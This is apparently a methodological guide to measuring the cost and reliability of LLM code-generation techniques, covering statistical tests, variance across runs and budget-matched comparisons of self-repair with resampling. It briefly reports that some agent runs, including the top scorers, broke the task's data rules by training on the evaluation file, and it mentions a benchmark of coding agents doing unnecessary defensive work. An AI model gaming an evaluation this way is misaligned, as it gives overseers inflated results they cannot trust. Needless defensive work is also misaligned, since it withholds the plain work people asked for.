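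One sample test in Huang and colleagues takes only a few dozen tokens to write but would take several minutes to run in ordinary Python. The problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The sample program compares every pair, and the test uses a list of 100,000 numbers with no close pair, so the program has to make about five billion comparisons before it can answer.

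Hardware can change the times even more than the technique does. Tian and Chen ran Qwen2.5-Coder on their own machines and used GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. AgentCoder used almost the same number of tokens with both, 16.90 and 16.84 million, but took 139.57 hours with Qwen2.5-Coder and 28.71 hours with GPT-4o-mini. It also went from slower than MetaGPT with Qwen2.5-Coder to slightly faster with GPT-4o-mini. Their description of the setup does not state the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests, so others cannot reproduce the hours, although the token counts should be roughly reproducible.

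Among techniques that use similar numbers of tokens, parallel calls make the biggest difference in time. Suppose that drafting a program takes 10 seconds and testing it takes 2. Ten independent drafts take 120 seconds if the harness runs them one at a time, but 12 seconds if it runs them all at once. A repair loop with ten rounds takes 120 seconds either way, because each repair starts from the previous program. With unlimited parallel calls, a technique's time overhead is the duration of its longest chain of dependent steps. This chain is short for resampling and long for a pipeline in which each role waits for the previous one.

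Running several problems at once shortens the evaluation but not the time each problem takes. If an evaluator runs 300 problems, 20 at a time, and each takes a minute, the evaluation finishes in 15 minutes. Dividing this by 300 gives 3 seconds per problem, but a user with one problem would still wait a minute. It is more useful to report the average time from the start to the end of each problem, along with the number of problems running at once.

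Providers also get faster and slower over the day, and they can change the software behind a model without notice. If all of one technique's runs happen on Monday and all of another's on Tuesday, these changes may account for some of the measured difference, so it is better to alternate between techniques. In their main experiments, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used identical machines, ran four jobs at a time on each, and ran every combination of agent and model on every machine, so that a slow machine would not affect just one combination.

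### When a time limit decides the result

Evaluators usually stop a run that takes too long and count the problem as unsolved, so a busy provider can lower Pass@1 even when the technique and the model stay the same. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to solve a problem and the limit is 30 minutes. At 20 seconds per step, it finishes in about 17 minutes. If the provider is busy and each step takes 40 seconds, the agent runs out of time after 45 steps.

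The effect differs between techniques. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* classified the failures of several harnesses and found that OpenCode's typically involved idle loops and running out of time. This happened with both models the paper tested. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more time, while others would have kept looping, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which are which.

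A time limit inside a technique can have a similar effect. If the harness stops each test after a few seconds, the program that compares every pair of 100,000 numbers fails the pipeline's own test. The harness then prompts the model to repair a program that may be correct, which adds tokens and time.

A limit on the amount of work depends less on the provider's speed than a limit on elapsed time does. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 600 turns per kernel and kept a 12-hour limit only as a safeguard. No result in their comparison with Huawei's workflow depended on the 12-hour limit. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each run 18,000 seconds of processor time for its Python programs and did not count the model's generation time, so slow replies did not use up the allowance. If users need an answer within a fixed time, a limit on elapsed time is appropriate, but the evaluator should report how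 many runs reached it.

Token and time overhead don't measure how fast the generated program runs. A pipeline can take ten minutes to write a program that runs in a millisecond. ENAMEL, a 2024 benchmark of code efficiency, measures program speed with eff@k, the expected best score among k programs. It scores each correct program by comparing its running time with that of an efficient reference solution, and it gives wrong programs zero.

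## Repeating runs and testing whether a difference is real

If an evaluator measures the same technique twice, the two Pass@1 scores will usually differ. One reason is that the problems are a sample. Another 300 problems from APPS would be a little easier or harder. The other is that the model rarely writes the same program twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If x is the chance that a technique solves a particular problem, and N is the number of problems, then:

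```
variance of the score = (variance of x across problems + average of x × (1 − x)) / N
```

The first term comes from which problems were drawn, and the second from how the model happened to answer them. Adding problems shrinks both terms, but rerunning the same problems shrinks only the second.

### How wide the interval is

For Pass@1 with one program per problem, the two terms add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the score. The standard error and the 95% confidence interval are therefore:

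```
standard error = sqrt(p × (1 − p) / N)
95% interval   = p ± 1.96 × standard error
```

A Pass@1 of 35% on 300 problems has an interval of plus or minus 5.4 points. On 112 problems, the size of the recent LiveCodeBench set described earlier, a score of 45% has an interval of plus or minus 9.2 points.

The interval for a gain is wider still, because both scores are uncertain. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to published gains. The last two come from *Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), which checks code with compilers and similar tools while the model is still writing it, and compares this with repairing finished programs.

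| Comparison | Problems | Gain, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair over direct prompting, APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 300 | 3.0 | −4.6 to 10.6 |
| MetaGPT over direct prompting, same setting | 300 | 7.7 | −0.1 to 15.4 |
| Specine over direct prompting, same setting | 300 | 22.7 | 14.9 to 30.4 |
| SpecCoder over its untrained model, APPS | 500 | 2.0 | −2.7 to 6.7 |
| Checking during generation, C to Rust | 300 | 9.7 | 3.0 to 16.3 |
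| Checking during generation, JavaScript to TypeScript | 150 | 12.7 | 1.7 to 23.6 |

Three of the six intervals include zero. Because the techniques ran on the same problems, the intervals are usually too wide, but a reader who has only the percentages can't calculate better ones.

The simple formula works poorly near 0% and 100%. Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the formula gives an interval of 98.8% to 100%. Dan and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead, which gives 98.4% to 99.8%. The Wilson interval is also better for hard contest problems, where a model may solve only a few.

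### Comparing techniques on the same problems

When two techniques attempt the same problems, an easy set helps both, so much of the luck in which problems were drawn cancels out. A paired comparison therefore looks at the difference between the two techniques on each problem.

Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in two harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, on all 642 tasks. Their pass rates and paired counts give this breakdown:

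| | OpenCode solves it | OpenCode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pi solves it | 610 | 6 |
| Pi fails | 17 | 9 |

The harnesses gave the same result on 619 tasks, which therefore say nothing about which is better. If they were equally good, each of the other 23 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks how often 23 tosses would come out at least as lopsided as 6 to 17:

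```
p = 2 × [C(23,0) + C(23,1) + ... + C(23,6)] / 2^23 = 0.035
```

The result, which Dan and colleagues report as 0.03, is below the usual threshold of 0.05. For GLM-5.3, mini-swe-agent alone solved 15 tasks and Pi alone solved 21, which gives p = 0.41. A split like that would be common with no real difference. In Python:

```python
from math import comb

def mcnemar(only_a, only_b):
    n, k = only_a + only_b, min(only_a, only_b)
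    return min(1, 2 * sum(comb(n, i) for i in range(k + 1)) / 2**n)
```

In the Kimi K3 example, pairing determines whether the interval for OpenCode's 1.7-point lead includes zero. The paired interval runs from 0.3 to 3.2 points, while treating the two scores as independent would give −0.2 to 3.6 points.

However, Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, three for each of three models. With nine tests at the 0.05 level, at least one false positive is fairly likely. Holm's correction accounts for this by requiring smaller p-values when there are more tests. The Kimi K3 result has the third smallest p-value of the nine, so it would need to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and it isn't. Two results for a third model, Inkling, pass easily. In one, Pi solved 18 tasks that OpenCode did not, while OpenCode solved 66 that Pi did not. In the other, Pi solved 27 tasks that mini-swe-agent did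 not, while mini-swe-agent solved 64 that Pi did not.

The same lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the techniques disagree. Self-repair solved nine more APPS problems than direct prompting with GPT-4o-mini. That lead is significant only if they disagreed on 17 problems or fewer, for example if self-repair alone solved 13 and direct prompting alone solved 4. MetaGPT's lead of 23 problems is significant with up to about 125 disagreements. Two techniques with unrelated results would disagree on about 140 problems, and techniques that tend to solve the same problems would disagree on fewer, so MetaGPT's lead is probably not just luck. Tian and Chen report only the totals, so neither case can be settled from their paper.

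When comparing a repair loop with direct prompting, an evaluator can reduce chance disagreements by using the loop's first draft as the direct-prompting program. The two techniques then differ only on problems where a repair changed whether the program passed.

### The bootstrap

McNemar's test handles only pass-or-fail results, but the bootstrap also works for the average pass ratio, token counts and averages over several runs. Li and colleagues use it to compute the intervals around SpecCoder's scores. For a test set of 165 problems, the bootstrap draws 165 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the score on that draw. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

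To compare two techniques, the evaluator draws problems and takes both results for each one:

```python
import random

def paired_bootstrap(a, b, rounds=10_000):
    n = len(a)
    gains = []
    for _ in range(rounds):
        pick = random.choices(range(n), k=n)
        gains.append(sum(a[i] - b[i] for i in pick) / n)
    gains.sort()
    return gains[int(0.025 * rounds)], gains[int(0.975 * rounds)]
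```

Here `a` and `b` hold one score per problem, in the same order. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, resamples complete pairs of tasks in this way. It reports the effect separately for each of three runs, and a test for a change between runs gives p = 0.43.

The ten methods in Li and colleagues' main comparison score between 16.6% and 18.6% on 500 APPS problems, a span of ten problems. Each score's interval extends about three to four points on either side, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

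One of the intervals also looks wrong. On CodeContests, SpecCoder and a competing method, FixAudit, both solved 15 of 165 problems, so bootstrapping gives nearly the same interval for both. But the paper reports plus or minus 4.2 points for FixAudit and 2.3 for SpecCoder. The formula above gives 4.4. SpecCoder's figure is close to a single standard error, so the paper may have reported that by mistake.

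Resampling problems also can't account for the luck of training. A second training run of SpecCoder would have produced a somewhat different model.

### What changes when nothing changes

*SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early agent for repository issues, reports six runs of the same setup with GPT-4 on 300 tasks. Each run solved between 52 and 56 tasks, but the solved tasks differed between runs. On average, one run solved 17.9% of the tasks and two runs combined solved 23.9%, so about 36 tasks were solved by only one of the two.

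The total number of tasks solved can vary between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in one harness solved between 107 and 132 tasks with the same settings. A gain of two or three points, measured from one run of each technique, may therefore be only random variation.

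Setting the temperature to zero does little to make runs repeatable. Floating-point rounding and the way a server batches requests still cause small differences, and an agent's later steps build on them. Two Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. Only the second fixed the bug. Temperature zero can also change the performance being measured. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

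To detect a true difference d between two techniques 80% of the time, with a run-to-run standard deviation of s, each technique needs about this many runs:

```
runs per technique = 16 × s² / d²
```

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. These numbers apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, and more runs on those tasks would not show that the gain holds on others.

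Miller calculates how quickly the benefit of repeated runs diminishes when the aim is to generalize to new problems. If the model's chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second run cuts the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. For a score of 50% on 300 problems, four runs shrink the interval from 5.7 points on either side to 4.0, and more runs can't shrink it below 3.3. For the same number of model calls, running 600 problems once gives a more precise score than running 300 problems twice.

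Repeated runs should not be counted as extra problems. Ten runs on 300 problems give 3,000 verdicts, and the simple formula would give a score of 35% an interval of plus or minus 1.7 points, which is much too narrow because the verdicts come from only 300 problems. Groups of related problems cause a similar error. Django tasks make up 231 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, so a technique that happens to suit Django would look better than it is. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which treats related problems as a group.

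*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value does not fix a comparison of single scores. The warning is too strong for random variation in sampling, because the model's answers to different problems vary independently and McNemar's test accounts for this. But it is right about anything that affects a whole run, such as a provider being overloaded or changing its software without notice that day. Only repeated runs, spread over time, can reveal these effects.

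### The same task, 52 times

Averaging over hundreds of problems hides how much an agent's results can vary between runs on a single problem. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task. The agent gets a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has at most 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above one that left on time, measured on a million flights the agent never sees.

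The three studies included 584 runs in total. In the main study, three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times with the same prompt, data and computing budget. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart. When two agents using the same model were compared on averages of three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. By the formula above, telling two agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the pair.

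A difference can also be statistically clear but hard to detect from single runs. Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. But if a team ran each model once, the smaller one would score higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs in the main study, including the seven that scored highest, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded them from the figures above. Keeping them would have raised the typical standard deviation to 0.0133.

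The required number of runs comes from one task with a continuous score, so it doesn't apply to a benchmark of 300 pass-or-fail problems, where much of the random variation averages out. It does apply to a team choosing an agent for one recurring job. Three attempts were enough to improve the score, since keeping the best rule-abiding program of the three gave a median 0.0081 higher than a single attempt.

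### Tokens and time

A few problems that use far more tokens than the rest can dominate an average token count. Suppose a technique uses 5,000 tokens on each of 294 problems but gets stuck on another six and uses 500,000 on each. The mean is 14,900 tokens and the median is 5,000. If only three problems get stuck in the next run, the mean falls to 9,950, although the technique hasn't changed and the median is still 5,000. The 95% interval for the first mean extends about 7,800 tokens on either side.

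Bai and colleagues found that identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ up to 30-fold in tokens, and Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 in three identical runs on the flight task. Failed runs contribute to the long tail of token use. In Dan and colleagues' harness comparison, the median failed run used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many completion tokens as the median solved run.

An evaluation should report both the median and the mean time and token use per problem. The median describes a typical problem, and the mean times the number of problems gives the total. The mean should have a bootstrap interval. For time, the 90th percentile is also useful, because users notice the slowest answers. To compare two techniques, it is best to give the ratio of their means and compute its interval by resampling the same problems for both.

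Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in cost but does not remove it. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code three times on 200 tasks. The average cost per task was $0.598, $0.525 and $0.515, so the first run cost 16% more than the third.

They also devised a cheaper alternative to repeating everything, which they estimated would cost about $7,500. They ran each baseline three times and most of the variants only once, and accepted a change if it exceeded 1.9 times the baseline's standard deviation. But three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, with a relative error of about 52% by their own calculation. Claude Code's three baseline scores happened to be 74.0%, 75.5% and 75.5%, so the rule would accept any gain above 1.65 points, or about three tasks of 200. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark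 of agents that maintain web applications, also reports standard deviations from three runs. It warns that these are poor estimates and that they do not account for the choice of its 32 applications.

### One test across many benchmarks

Many papers on code generation test significance across benchmarks instead of across problems. Tian and Chen compare Specine with each of ten other techniques on 20 "subjects", each pairing one of four models with one of five benchmarks. They apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Specine had the highest Pass@1 in all 20, and they report p-values below 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

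The test assumes that the 20 differences are independent, but they are not. APPS-Eval and the extended CodeContests reuse the problems of the original versions, so the 20 subjects come from only three sets of problems, each used with four models. If Specine happens to suit the APPS sample, it gains on up to eight subjects at once. Counting each set once per model leaves 12 pairs, for which the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0005. Counting each set only once leaves three pairs and raises that minimum to 0.25, so no result could be significant.

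The reported p-value is also too small for the stated design. Even if all 20 differences favour one technique, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/2²⁰, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. A p-value below 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ requires at least 23 pairs, or 22 with a one-sided test. Tian and Chen do not say what they paired. They may have combined Pass@1 with AvgPassRatio, which would add pairs but little independent evidence.

The 20 wins show that Specine's lead was consistent across these models and problem sets, and its gains over direct prompting are far too large to be luck. However, the wins do not show that Specine beats the strongest alternative on any given benchmark. For example, with Qwen2.5-Coder on CodeContests, it solved 17 problems and the next best technique solved 15. The p-value also does not measure the size of the gain, since a lead of one problem on every subject would give the same p-value.

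A test on problems would be more informative. For each of the 765 distinct problems, the evaluator can average each technique's results over the four models and bootstrap the differences between techniques, so that each problem counts once instead of once per model.

### A procedure

1. Before the main experiment, choose the main measure, the comparisons to test and the smallest gain that would matter. If there are several comparisons, apply Holm's correction.
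2. Check that there are enough problems. If two techniques disagree on a fifth of the problems, one run of each on 300 problems can reliably detect only a gain of about seven points. Detecting three points would take about 1,700 problems. If new problems are available, adding them is better than adding repeats.
3. Run direct prompting and the main competitor at least three times each, alternating between them. Use the spread to estimate how many runs the formula requires, and treat the estimate as rough. If the budget can't cover them, state the smallest gain that the experiment could have detected.
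4. Average each technique's repeats on each problem, so that a problem solved in two of three runs scores 0.67. Never report only the best run.
5. Subtract the two averages for each problem and compute a paired bootstrap interval for the mean difference. With a single run of each technique, McNemar's test also works.
6. Do the same for tokens and time, with ratios instead of differences, and report medians beside the means.

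The paper should state the number of problems and runs, the score of every run, the interval for each gain, and the number of problems that only one of the two techniques solved. It should also include a file with one row for each combination of technique, problem and run, listing the verdict, the tests passed and failed, the four token counts, the time, and whether the run hit a limit. With that file, a reader can test a comparison missing from the paper, or pair a new technique with the old ones without rerunning the old ones.

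## Comparing self-repair with resampling at equal cost

A repair loop calls the model more often than direct prompting does, so it can solve more problems even if its repairs are no better than fresh attempts. To tell whether repair helps, an evaluator has to compare it with resampling, which uses the same budget to run the original prompt again.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a fresh draw solves a problem with probability p, and a repair costs as much as m fresh draws. Spending the same budget on fresh draws would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, so a repair is worth its cost only if its success rate r is higher than that:

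```
break-even r = 1 − (1 − p)^m
```

If a new sample passes with probability p = 0.3 and one repair uses as many tokens as m = 3 samples, the break-even success rate for repair is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A repair that succeeds half the time would be a worse use of the tokens than three new samples.

The value of m depends on which tokens the evaluator counts. In the list problem from the first section, a fresh draw used 140 tokens, while the explanation and the fix together used 480, so m is about 3.4 and the break-even rate is 71%. If the evaluator counts only generated tokens, a draw uses 60 and a repair 100, so m is about 1.7 and the break-even rate falls to 45%. Leaving out prompt tokens understates how many tokens repair uses, because repair prompts contain the failed program and its error message.

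The value of p also needs care, because the loop repairs only problems on which the first draft failed, and those tend to be the harder ones. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark with probability 0.6 and the other half never, so that p averages 0.3. After one draft per problem, the failures consist of 20% of the benchmark from the easy half and 50% from the hard half. A new draw solves only 17% of these failures, and three new draws solve 27%. The break-even rate is therefore 27%, not 66%. For any mix of problems, it is:

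```
break-even r = average of (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^m) / average of (1 − p)
```

Both averages cover all the problems. The evaluator can measure the rate directly by resampling on the problems whose first draft failed.

The drop can be much larger after several failures. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, collected 290 problem-model pairs, using small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters), in which all eight earlier drafts had failed the public tests. Four more draws per pair solved only 26 of them, or 9.0%. A repair that costs as much as four draws would need to solve about one in eleven of these pairs to do as well.

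### Repair trees and pass@t

The budget-matched test of self-repair goes back to Olausson and colleagues, who worked with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model Code Llama in 2023. They describe a run as a repair tree. The problem statement is the root, and the model writes n_p drafts from it. For each failed draft, it then writes n_fr repairs, each together with an explanation of the failure. The number of programs in the full tree is:

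```
k = n_p + n_p × n_fr
```

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" compares the pass rate of self-repair with that of k fresh draws, where k is the total number of drafts and repairs. On 300 APPS problems with GPT-4, ten drafts with one repair each (k = 20) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh draws. Two drafts with ten repairs each (k = 22) had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 fresh draws. If fresh draws solved 60% of the problems, self-repair would solve about 63% in the first case and 58% in the second.

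The other models followed the same pattern. More drafts helped repair relative to the baseline, while more repairs per draft rarely justified the extra computation. Olausson and colleagues argue that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. The gains were small even with many drafts. On APPS, GPT-4 beat its baseline by at most 8%, GPT-3.5 gained slightly at the largest numbers of drafts, and Code Llama mostly matched or trailed its baseline. Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval.

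Counting programs ignores the cost of the explanations, so the paper also reports pass@t, the pass rate at the average number of tokens that a given setting generates. Each setting becomes a point on a graph of pass rate against tokens. There are two versions:

- In batched pass@t, the model writes all the drafts at once and all the repairs at once, and the repairs cost tokens only if every draft failed.
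- In sequential pass@t, the model writes one draft, tries to repair it, and then moves on to the next, stopping at the first program that passes.

The pattern was the same in both versions, but repair did somewhat worse in the sequential version, especially when resampling already did well. Both versions count only generated tokens, so they leave out repair's longer prompts.

Generating new trees for every combination of n_p and n_fr would have taken too much compute, so Olausson and colleagues generated one large tree per problem, with 50 drafts and up to 25 repairs per draft, and drew 1,000 random subtrees from it for every setting. This makes it practical to test many settings, but it has two weaknesses. First, the small error bars show only how much the subtrees varied, and a different sample of 300 problems could change the ratios by more. Second, they drew with replacement, and if a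 single draw could include the same draft twice, the estimates are too low, like those from the pass@k shortcut described earlier. The error would be largest for the baseline, which takes up to 50 drafts from a pool of 50, while repair takes at most 25.

Because the loop could see every test, the scores are closer to pass@k than to Pass@1, for the repair trees and the baseline alike.

Part of the problem was the quality of the explanations. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, explained the bugs in 40 failing GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in seven of 80. The study did not record how long the people took, so it doesn't show whether their help was worth the time.

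### Two studies from 2026

Two more recent studies ran the same kind of comparison and reached opposite conclusions about cost. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. After a failed first draft, the model had up to eight retries, with one of four prompts:

- Resampling repeats the original prompt.
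- The placebo adds the failed program and a notice that it is wrong.
- Feedback adds the failed program, a failing input, and the expected and actual outputs.
- Reflection adds an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The placebo differs from feedback only in omitting the test results, so comparing the two shows whether those results help. The table gives the share of problems solved after eight retries, with the number of generated tokens in brackets.

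| Model | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% (63K) | 68.8% (90K) | 68.8% (129K) | 68.8% (345K) |
| 3B | 77.8% (76K) | 70.9% (89K) | 73.5% (84K) | 74.3% (284K) |
| 7B | 82.0% (49K) | 80.2% (59K) | 81.0% (55K) | 82.8% (122K) |

For the smallest model, feedback scored 12.2 points higher than direct prompting but 6.1 points lower than resampling. Without the resampling baseline, feedback would have looked like a clear success. Feedback never differed significantly from the placebo. At 7B, the differences between resampling and the other three prompts were all small enough to be due to chance.

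The abstract reports that resampling used 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens, but that range applies only to the comparison with reflection. Ordinary feedback used about twice as many tokens as resampling at 1.5B parameters and about 10% more at 3B and 7B.

Verma attributes the losses to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the failed program. When the prompt contained that program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Longer prompts don't explain the losses, since adding solved examples from other problems had no significant effect.

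*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) instead found that repair saved 11% to 54% of tokens. It compared up to four rounds of repair with five independent samples on the 164 HumanEval problems, for four models. The last column below is an estimate of the tokens resampling would have used if it had stopped at the first correct program.

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Repair tokens | Resampling tokens | Resampling with early stopping |
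|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 | 131 | 195K | 219K | 101K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 153 | 149 | 112K | 231K | 78K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 147 | 141 | 155K | 255K | 101K |
| Qwen3 32B | 152 | 152 | 102K | 223K | 66K |

The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects cost:

| | Verma | Arimbur |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5B to 7B | 8B to 70B |
| Problems | 378 | 164 |
| Attempts per problem | Up to 9 | Up to 5 |
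| Tests that supply the feedback | The scoring tests | The scoring tests |
| Repair stops | At the first pass | At the first pass |
| Resampling stops | At the first pass | Apparently after all five draws |
| Tokens counted | Generated only | Prompt and generated |
| Temperature | 0.8 for all retries | 0 for repair, 0.8 for resampling |

### What explains the disagreement

The stopping rule probably explains the token savings, because resampling appears to have made all five draws for every problem. Five draws on 164 problems make 820 calls, so the 8B model's 219,000 tokens average 267 per call, which is plausible for a HumanEval prompt and a short function. If resampling had stopped at the first correct draft, Qwen3 32B, which solved 144 problems on its first draft, would have needed at most about 244 calls, averaging 914 tokens each. The calls in its repair run averaged only about 450 tokens,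 even though repair prompts are longer.

Repair, by contrast, used one call on each problem that the first draft solved. Arimbur instead attributes the savings to repair generating only the corrected function, while resampling writes a complete solution. In HumanEval, however, the complete solution is usually a single function.

The estimate in the last column of the results table assumes the first sampled draft solves as many problems as the first draft in the repair run. It counts five draws for every other problem, which is too many for any that a second or third draw would solve. Even so, resampling would have used 31% to 48% fewer tokens than repair. A first draft at temperature 0.8 may solve fewer problems than one at zero, which would raise the estimate. But for Llama 3.3 70B, the closest case, repair would use fewer tokens only if the number solved by the first draft fell from 136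 to about 106.

The same figures give a rough value for m. Subtracting the tokens used by the first drafts leaves 850 to 1,000 tokens for each repair call, as many as 3.2 to 3.5 fresh draws would use. Based on the share of problems solved with five draws, 3.2 to 3.5 fresh draws would have solved about 33% to 39% of the first-draft failures. The first repair round fixed about as many for Llama 3.3 70B (39%) and Scout (38%), but only 20% for Qwen3 32B and 19% for the 8B model.

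The other differences matter less for cost. Arimbur's study counted prompt tokens, which should have worked against repair, while Verma's left them out, which should have helped it. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, prompts with the failed program and its test results were over three times as long as the original prompts.

Model strength explains some of the difference in correctness. Where the studies' model sizes are closest, resampling is slightly ahead of repair, by 1.0 point at 7B and 3.0 points at 8B. Verma also found that anchoring did less damage as first drafts improved. A DeepSeek-Coder model that solved 20% of the problems with its first draft did 13.8 points worse with the placebo than with resampling, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which solved 71%, did only 1.9 points worse. If that trend continued for stronger models, repair would draw level with resampling, which is roughly the result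 for the larger models in the HumanEval study.

But the results for those larger models don't show that repair is ahead. Repair led by four problems with Llama 3.3 70B and by six with Scout. By McNemar's test, a lead of four can't be significant, and a lead of six is significant only if resampling solved nothing that repair missed. The temperatures also differed, so even a real lead might not come from the error messages.

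### What remains unexplained

Repair doesn't always beat resampling for larger models. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 167 LiveCodeBench problems and kept the private tests for scoring. Independent samples did better than the same number of sequential attempts, even when the model saw the errors from the public tests before each new attempt. In Arimbur's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from repair on MBPP than any other model (30.0 points), but the resampling comparison did not include it.

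Repair and resampling may use different numbers of tokens to produce the same number of solutions, which may put repair at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues found that the model reasoned for much less time once its prompt included an earlier solution. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. Some of the gap may therefore come from using fewer tokens on later attempts. Prompt length does not explain the gap, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code made no clear difference to accuracy.

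Older results were also mixed. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) allowed three attempts and one submission per CodeContests problem, with public tests for feedback. With repair instead of separate drafts, the share of problems solved fell from 27.6% to 23.1% for GPT-4o and rose from 32.9% to 35.4% for Llama 3.1 405B.

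It is also unclear how much the content of the feedback matters. İşcan also used a placebo, replacing the failing test cases in the prompt with the same number of generic reminders. On the 290 pairs, prompts with the failed program alone led to 8 solutions, adding reminders led to 11, and adding real test cases led to 26. So the test cases helped, unlike in Verma's study, but resampling also produced 26 solutions. The choice of problems may be responsible, since eight drafts had already failed on them.

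### When a fresh draw is expensive

Repair has an advantage when regenerating code uses more tokens than fixing it. In Sun and colleagues' study of faulty kernels for Huawei's AI chips, a regeneration used 2.85 times as many tokens as a repair, so m is about 0.35. One regeneration solved 25.9% of the 27 kernels on average, which makes the break-even rate about 10%. Their repair agent fixed 66.7%, compared with 40.7% for the best of three regenerations. Part of this lead comes from the agent's access to a knowledge base of known fixes, since its success rate fell without it.

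Restarting a long agent run means exploring the codebase again. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined coding agents after they had used 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token total limit and restarted some of them. In all 56 configurations, letting every run continue solved more problems and cost less. Between 91% and 100% of the runs needed more tokens than a restart would have had left. Short benchmark problems don't require this exploration, so results on them don't transfer to repository work.

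### Building the resampling baseline

The baseline is a short program. It asks for fresh drafts until one passes the public tests or the budget runs out, and then submits the draft that passed the most:

```python
def resample(problem, budget):
    drafts, spent = [], 0
    while spent < budget:
        program, tokens = ask_model(problem.statement)
        spent += tokens
        passed = count_passed(program, problem.public_tests)
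        drafts.append((passed, program))
        if passed == len(problem.public_tests):
            break
    best = max(drafts, key=lambda d: d[0])
    return best[1], spent
```

The private tests score the returned program afterwards, for both resampling and the repair loop. `tokens` should include both the prompt and the reply. The last draft can exceed the budget, so the repair loop's last call must be allowed to exceed it too. In the list problem, a budget of 620 tokens covers four drafts of 140 tokens each, and the fifth brings the total to 700.

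**The budget should be one limit for all problems.** If resampling instead got the number of tokens repair used on each problem, it would get few tries where repair succeeded quickly and many where repair failed. Both techniques usually stop before reaching a common limit, so the limits may need adjusting until average token use matches. Ideally, the evaluator runs both at several limits and plots Pass@1 against average tokens, since the better technique can change with the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that splitting a budget into parallel runs helped only once each run had enough tokens to make progress.

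**The resampling baseline needs a sound way to choose its answer.** In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), the baseline generated three database queries and kept the first that returned any result. It did worse than a single query, even though it had the same budget as the repair method. For code, public tests are the obvious filter. If several drafts tie, model-written tests can separate them, but the tokens used to write those tests should count towards the budget. If the repair loop uses model-written tests, the baseline should have access to the same ones.

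Temperature matters more for resampling than for repair because, at temperature zero, resampling keeps producing nearly the same program, while each repair prompt is different. The resampling baseline therefore needs a temperature above zero.

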